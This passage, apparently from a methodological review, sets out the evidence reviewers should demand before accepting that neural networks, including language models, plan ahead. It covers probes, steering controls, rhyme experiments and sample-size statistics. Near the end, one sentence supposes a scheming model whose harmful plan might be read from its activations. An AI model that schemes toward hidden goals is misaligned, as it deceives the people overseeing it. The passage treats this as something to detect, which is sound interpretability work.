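The Sokoban network's layout is also unusually well suited to its game. Its activations form a grid that matches the board, and it applies the same weights at every square, just as the game applies the same rules. This makes a rule such as "extend the route by one square" easy for the network to learn and for researchers to find. Language models have no such map of the text to come, and no fixed rule determines what follows a sentence.

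Another difference is that the Sokoban network can process an unchanged board repeatedly before it commits to a course of action, whereas a standard language model gets more computation only by writing more tokens. The closest parallel to walking in circles is therefore a model that writes out its reasoning, and much of any plan would appear in that text.

Jenner and colleagues warn that chess may favour look-ahead more than most tasks do. A chess player who ignores the opponent's reply soon loses, but a writer can usually finish a sentence without having planned how it ends.

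## What should a reviewer ask for before accepting that a model plans?

A reviewer should first identify exactly what a paper claims about planning, because different claims need different evidence. To show that a model plans both forward and backward, researchers have to change an early representation of the target and see both the ending and the steps before it change to match. To show that a model *usually* plans, they have to repeat this on many prompts that they did not select based on the results.

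### What critics have asked for

Peer review of these papers was less conclusive than usual. Hanna and Ameisen, Maar and colleagues, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues all published at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. During the discussion period, someone exploited the review website and released the names of authors and reviewers. ICLR (2026) then received reports of threats and collusion. The organisers froze the discussion, reset every score to its value before the authors replied, and gave each paper a new area chair, the person who weighs the reviews. The new chairs had to infer how the discussion would have ended.

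Maar reported on Manifund, a site where researchers raise money for projects, that the reviewers had given the rhyme paper one 8 and two 4s and could not change their scores. The conference later accepted the paper. Maar's post doesn't give the reviewers' reasons, and because the scores were fixed, we can't tell from them whether the authors' replies would have satisfied the reviewers.

Researchers' published criticisms of one another are more useful because they identify particular weaknesses and later experiments often respond to them. Hanna and Ameisen object that most earlier work looked inside models for evidence of a goal but not for reasoning towards it. Their objection covers the probes of Dong and colleagues and also Pochinkov (2025), who tried to read the topic of a model's next paragraph from its activations just before the paragraph began. They want causal evidence because, without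 it, researchers will call too many things planning.

Maar and colleagues criticise the Haiku study by Lindsey and colleagues for relying on a few persuasive examples from one closed model, which outsiders cannot check. In the funding proposal, Maar went further and called it a single piece of evidence from a single prompt. That is unfair, because Lindsey and colleagues also injected words into 25 other poems. But their evidence for backward planning comes mainly from one couplet. Maar and colleagues responded by testing 23 open models, which cost $600 to $800 in computing.

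Taufeeque and colleagues pointed out that Bush and colleagues had shown causal effects on handcrafted toy Sokoban levels. This mattered because interventions succeeded less often on difficult levels.

### Five claims, from weak to strong

The table ranks the claims in this field by strength. For each claim, it gives the evidence a reviewer should expect and the main rival explanation that evidence must rule out.

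| Claim | Evidence needed | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The output is varied or coherent | Samples | None for the claim itself, but a model that improvises can produce the same samples |
| The target is readable early | A probe that beats a text-only classifier and a control task on new prompts | The probe works out the target from something else in the activations |
| An early representation of the target causes the ending | Changing it early produces the intended new ending more often than control changes do | The experimenter changed a cue that the model looks up later, or damaged the model |
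| The target shapes the steps in between | The same change produces earlier steps that suit the new target, even when someone tests them without the cue or the steering | The topic explains the wording, or one altered token changed everything after it |
| The model compares and revises options | Changing where one option leads changes the choice, and the model follows a new plan after the old one fails | Several options are active together, but the model never evaluates them |

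The claims are best judged separately, because a paper can establish a stronger one without establishing all the weaker ones. For example, the fourth claim is true of Leela's network but the third is not, because the network plans backward but not forward.

Two models on the same rung can plan very differently. A blog post, *Axes of planning in LLMs partial lit review*, separates how far ahead a model looks, how specific its plan is, how many possibilities it considers and how long it sticks to one. The claim "the model plans its rhyme" leaves open whether the model has chosen a sound or a specific word, whether it chose at the line break or two words from the end, and whether it kept one candidate or several. A reviewer can reasonably ask the authors which of these they mean.

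To reach the top rung, a network has to represent what its options lead to. The Sokoban network partly meets this requirement. The later study by Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network's weights encode how each action changes a position. They describe this as part of a learned transition model, which predicts the next game state from the current state and an action.

Some authors word their claims carefully enough to make the reviewer's job easy. Jenner and colleagues write in their abstract that future moves matter to Leela's output "in certain board states", which fits the way they selected their puzzles. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, in their final abstract, count only two things as properties of planning: how far ahead a model's computations reach and whether it considers alternative continuations. They treat identifying which earlier computations a prediction draws on as a separate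 use of their method, which is sensible because a model can draw on earlier computations without having a target.

### Checking a causal experiment

A reviewer should ask for an intervention that comes well before the target and then stops. Steering that continues while the model writes may change the ending directly, as could have happened in the reasoning experiments by Cox and colleagues and by Esakkiraja and colleagues. Researchers should also try other positions, since an intervention that works only at the last token before a rhyme shows just that the next word can still change. Sion adds that activations recorded before a model's output may still come after its decision. A probe on the last token of a prompt may be reading a choice that the network made several layers or tokens earlier.

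A reviewer should ask whether the researchers said, before running the experiment, which new ending the intervention would produce. In Hanna and Ameisen's patching test on stories, for example, only a switch to the other story's animal is evidence that the patch carried a plan, because a switch to any other animal could come from disturbing the model.

**Control directions.** Researchers usually compare their steering direction with random directions of the same size. This comparison matters even when the raw success rate is high. In the Sokoban experiment by Bush and colleagues, steering succeeded more often on the walking levels than on the pushing levels, but so did random directions. Steering beat them by 71.0 percentage points on the walking levels and 76.5 on the pushing levels, so the pushing result is slightly better.

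A random direction is an easy control to beat, though. If *u* is the direction for some feature and *r* is a random direction, both of length 1, in activations made up of *d* numbers, then on average

$$(u \cdot r)^2 = \frac{1}{d}$$

Gemma-4-31B has 5,376 numbers at each layer and position, so a random direction typically overlaps with a particular feature's direction by only about 1/√5376, or 0.014. Adding a random vector of ordinary size therefore barely affects that feature. A more demanding control is to add the direction for a different concept at equal strength. For example, to show that steering towards "rabbit" makes the phrase "like a" more common, researchers could also steer towards "green" and check that the phrase does not become more common.

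Matching the strength takes care when researchers multiply features instead of adding a direction. Multiplying a feature by five adds 16 units if its activation was 4, but only 2 if it was 0.5. A control that boosts the same number of random features could therefore change the model's activations much less, unless the researchers also match the total size of the change.

Strong steering can turn a model's output into nonsense, and authors sometimes leave those outputs out of their results. Suppose steering turns 60 of 100 lines into nonsense, and 30 of the other 40 end in the planned word. The success rate is 75% if the authors exclude the nonsense lines and 30% if they count them as failures. A reviewer should ask for both rates, and for the share of nonsense lines under the control directions.

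**The target should not be in the prompt.** If it is, the model may only be attending to it, so Nainani and colleagues did not judge whether the model was planning in such cases. A similar problem arises if a cue, such as the last word of a first line, determines the target, or if the model remembers the target from training. To avoid memorised couplets, Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3 32B write new ones on 43 topics and used their first lines, 985 in all.

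A probe's target can also be identifiable from the prompt without anyone noticing. Sion planned to probe for the last state on the branch that a model rejects. Before recording any activations, Sion checked 300 trial problems and found that this state always had the lowest reward printed in the prompt. A program that picked the smallest number would have scored perfectly, so Sion changed the target to a state in the middle of the branch.

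Researchers often try an intervention at every layer and report the best result. Suppose an intervention does nothing, and lines end in the target rhyme 10% of the time by chance. With 40 layers and 20 independent samples at each, the chance that at least one layer shows a rate of 25% or more is about 83%. Many of the effects in this field are far too large to come from picking the best layer, but a weak effect easily could. Reviewers should therefore ask researchers to choose the layer on one set of prompts and report the result on another.

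### Sion's requirements and contrasts

*Before the Choice* sets out the most explicit standards for this kind of research. Sion lists five requirements for claiming that a model represents a possible future:

1. The researchers define the future target clearly.
2. They measure it before the model's output, at a stated place in the network.
3. The signal changes when they change the alternatives.
4. They rule out that the probe reconstructs the target from the prompt, the model's choice or the labels of the candidates.
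5. They show that the probe works, by having it find something known to be there, testing it on new cases and collecting enough data.

A study that met all five criteria would still reach only the second rung of the ladder. Sion states that such a study would support a claim about what the activations contain but would not show that the model had simulated anything.

Sion also describes four contrasts, which are experiments that separate one explanation from another.

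| Contrast | What the researchers do | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative specificity | Swap what follows on the rejected branch while keeping the model's choice the same | The signal follows that alternative |
| Reconstruction resistance | Compare the probe with simpler ones that receive only the prompt, the choice or the labels, and with equally flexible ones | The shortcuts tested don't explain the signal |
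| Prospective computation | Make the search harder or easier and measure how the activations change | The model may be using a particular kind of computation |
| Causal intervention | Alter the representation of a possible future and measure the predicted effect | The representation contributes to the choice, if the intervention altered nothing else |

Sion carried out only the first two and presents the scheme as provisional. The fourth largely overlaps with the upper rungs of the ladder.

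The third contrast raises the question of whether the network worked out the future during this run or retrieved it from something it had learned. The ladder mostly leaves this question out. Some reinforcement-learning systems store predictions of which states tend to follow which, and can choose flexibly without simulating each path. A language model could similarly have learned that `[1]` tends to follow `sorted`. Such retrieval is compatible with planning in the loose sense, because a stored association can still make a model choose earlier words that fit a later one. But it is a serious alternative explanation to planning in the strict sense, which requires predicting consequences.

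### How general is the result?

One good example, such as Haiku's couplet, can show that a model is able to plan. But if a researcher picks one prompt at random and finds a plan, the 95% confidence interval for the share of prompts on which the model plans runs from 2.5% to 100%. Ten successes on ten random prompts would raise the lower end to about 69%. Neither calculation applies to prompts that researchers selected because their results were clear.

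The number of prompts is only one part of generality. A reviewer should also ask about:

- **Targets.** An experiment that used only nouns like "accountant" would have overstated Qwen-3's ability, since its planning features hardly affect "a".
- **Tasks.** A model that plans its articles may not plan its rhymes, as Qwen-3 also shows.
- **Distances.** The authors should report the effect separately for each number of steps between the intervention and the target, since an average could hide a plan that reaches only one word ahead.
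- **Models.** The researchers should include different families and different training runs, as well as different sizes.

*Where's the Plan?* includes a useful check that varies both task and distance. Ma and Rui trained probes to predict later tokens in ordinary text from the Pile, a large collection of documents. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than a baseline that used only token frequencies. The rhyme probes did far better over about the same distance, so it is less likely that they were picking up something found in all text. The difference also means that a result about couplets is a poor guide to what the same model does in prose.

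In games, Bush and colleagues have begun testing other networks and tasks. In conference slides, they report preliminary evidence of planning in a Sokoban network that has no memory between steps, and evidence of a different, forward-only kind of planning in the game Mini PacMan. The second result is useful because their original Sokoban network searches both forwards and backwards, and a claim about planning in general shouldn't depend on searching in both directions.

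A long list of models can be less varied than it looks. The 23 models in the study by Maar and colleagues come from four families, and most are base and assistant versions of the same networks. If something in how Google trains its Gemma models makes them store rhymes at the line break, testing six Gemma models provides little more evidence about other companies' models than testing two.

### Counting prompts instead of samples

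The same problem affects samples from one prompt, and here a reviewer can calculate its size. Suppose researchers draw 20 samples from each of five prompts. They have 100 lines, but lines from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together because the prompt's topic and rhyme affect all of them.

Let *n* be the total number of samples, *m* the number from each prompt, σ² the variance of a single result, and ρ the correlation between two results from the same prompt. Each sample shares its prompt with *m* − 1 others, so the variance of the average is

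$$\text{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

With independent samples, it would be only σ²/*n*. The 100 lines are therefore worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho} = \frac{100}{1 + 19 \times 0.5} \approx 9.5$$

when ρ is 0.5. If half of the lines ended in the intended word, a researcher who treated them as independent would report a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The correct margin is about 32.

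Drawing more samples from the same prompts hardly helps. With 1,000 samples from each of the five prompts, the effective number of independent observations rises only from 9.5 to 10. Fifty prompts with two samples each require no more samples than the original experiment and are equivalent to about 67 independent observations. The 1,000 couplets that Maar and colleagues generated for each pair of rhymes came from 20 first lines, and would be equivalent to about 39 independent observations if ρ were 0.5.

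Ma and Rui used this design, with five pairs of prompts and 20 samples per pair. They correctly treated the pair as the unit of independence and computed their intervals by repeatedly drawing five pairs at random, with repeats allowed. The width of their interval for Gemma-3-27B, 0.48 to 0.78, suggests that ρ was nearer 0.1 than 0.5, which would make their 100 samples about as informative as roughly 34 independent ones.

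Even so, the interval is probably too narrow. It comes from 10,000 resamples of five pairs, which can produce only 126 different combinations, and resampling tends to understate uncertainty with so few pairs. A standard interval for the average of five numbers would run from about 0.39 to 0.87. The conclusion still holds, because altering the line break in the largest Qwen3 and Llama models had almost no effect. But a reviewer could fairly have asked for 20 more pairs, which would have required no new method.

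### Is this too much to ask?

By these standards, some well-known evidence of planning in animals would look incomplete. Sion describes recordings that Johnson and Redish (2007) made from the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, as rats reached a difficult junction in a maze. The activity briefly represented places ahead of the rat, first along one path and then along another. The finding is on the second rung because it comes from reading those places from the recordings. If neuroscientists take it seriously as evidence about how rats consider their options, demanding more from a study of a language model may seem unreasonable.

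Researchers can run a network twice from exactly the same state, change one representation in the second run, and compare every later step, which nobody can do with a rat. When this direct test is available and easy to run, a paper that leaves it out should make a weaker claim.

The objection that a test is too expensive is stronger for transcoders. According to Maar and colleagues, training one like Anthropic's takes days on an expensive processor even for a modest model, so requiring one for every study would shut out most researchers. Most of the checks above, including control directions, new prompts and an honest count of failures, can use the same equipment as the original experiment. Only the companies that own closed models can run these tests on them, so a reviewer may have to accept a narrower claim or ask the company for a replication on an open model.

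A high standard of evidence could also lead people to overlook real plans, such as one spread over several tokens. If a model were scheming, missing its plan could be much worse than a false alarm. A developer who can read a harmful target from a model's activations should investigate even if nobody has shown that the target shapes the words before it. The standard applies to a paper's conclusions, and a company can reasonably act on weaker evidence.

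The full ladder is too much to ask of a single study. A paper that uses good baselines and shows only that a target is readable is still useful if its title and abstract claim no more.

### What a null result permits

When researchers look for a plan and don't find one, the result applies directly to the method and prompts they used and the parts of the network they examined. A reviewer can check several things to judge whether it applies more widely.

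The model has to be able to do the task. Sion set a minimum score of 70% before testing any models. The first, Qwen3-4B, chose the better of two moves on only nine of 16 easy problems, so Sion dropped it. Two models with 32 billion parameters also fell short, scoring 61% and 55%. Gemma-4-31B was right on all 60 easy problems in a later check, and on 48 of 60 harder ones. If Sion had probed the first three models and found no evidence of planning, the most likely explanation would have been that they were guessing.

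The method also has to detect an effect when there is one, and the study has to be large enough. Under a rule Sion set in advance, the main test would count as insufficient, whatever its result, if it had fewer than 180 usable pairs of problems or if the pairs came from fewer than 100 independently generated families. Such a rule keeps readers from taking a small study's null result as evidence that the effect is absent.

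Authors should then report how large an effect they could have missed. If an intervention never works in *n* independent cases, the true rate could still be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

at 95% confidence. That is 3% for 100 cases and 45% for five. So if researchers patch the line break in five randomly chosen pairs of prompts and see no effect in any of them, the model might still plan there in nearly half of all such pairs. This is a real gap in the evidence from patching that Qwen3 and Llama models do not plan at the line break, although Maar and colleagues also found little effect there when they steered with many more first lines.

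The opposite danger is that believers in planning can explain away every failure by suggesting that the plan was somewhere else. Sion warns against this, and says that a null result from a sufficiently sensitive and powerful test must be allowed to count against a specific version of the hypothesis. Anyone who still thinks the plan is at another layer or token should say which one, and what result there would change their mind.
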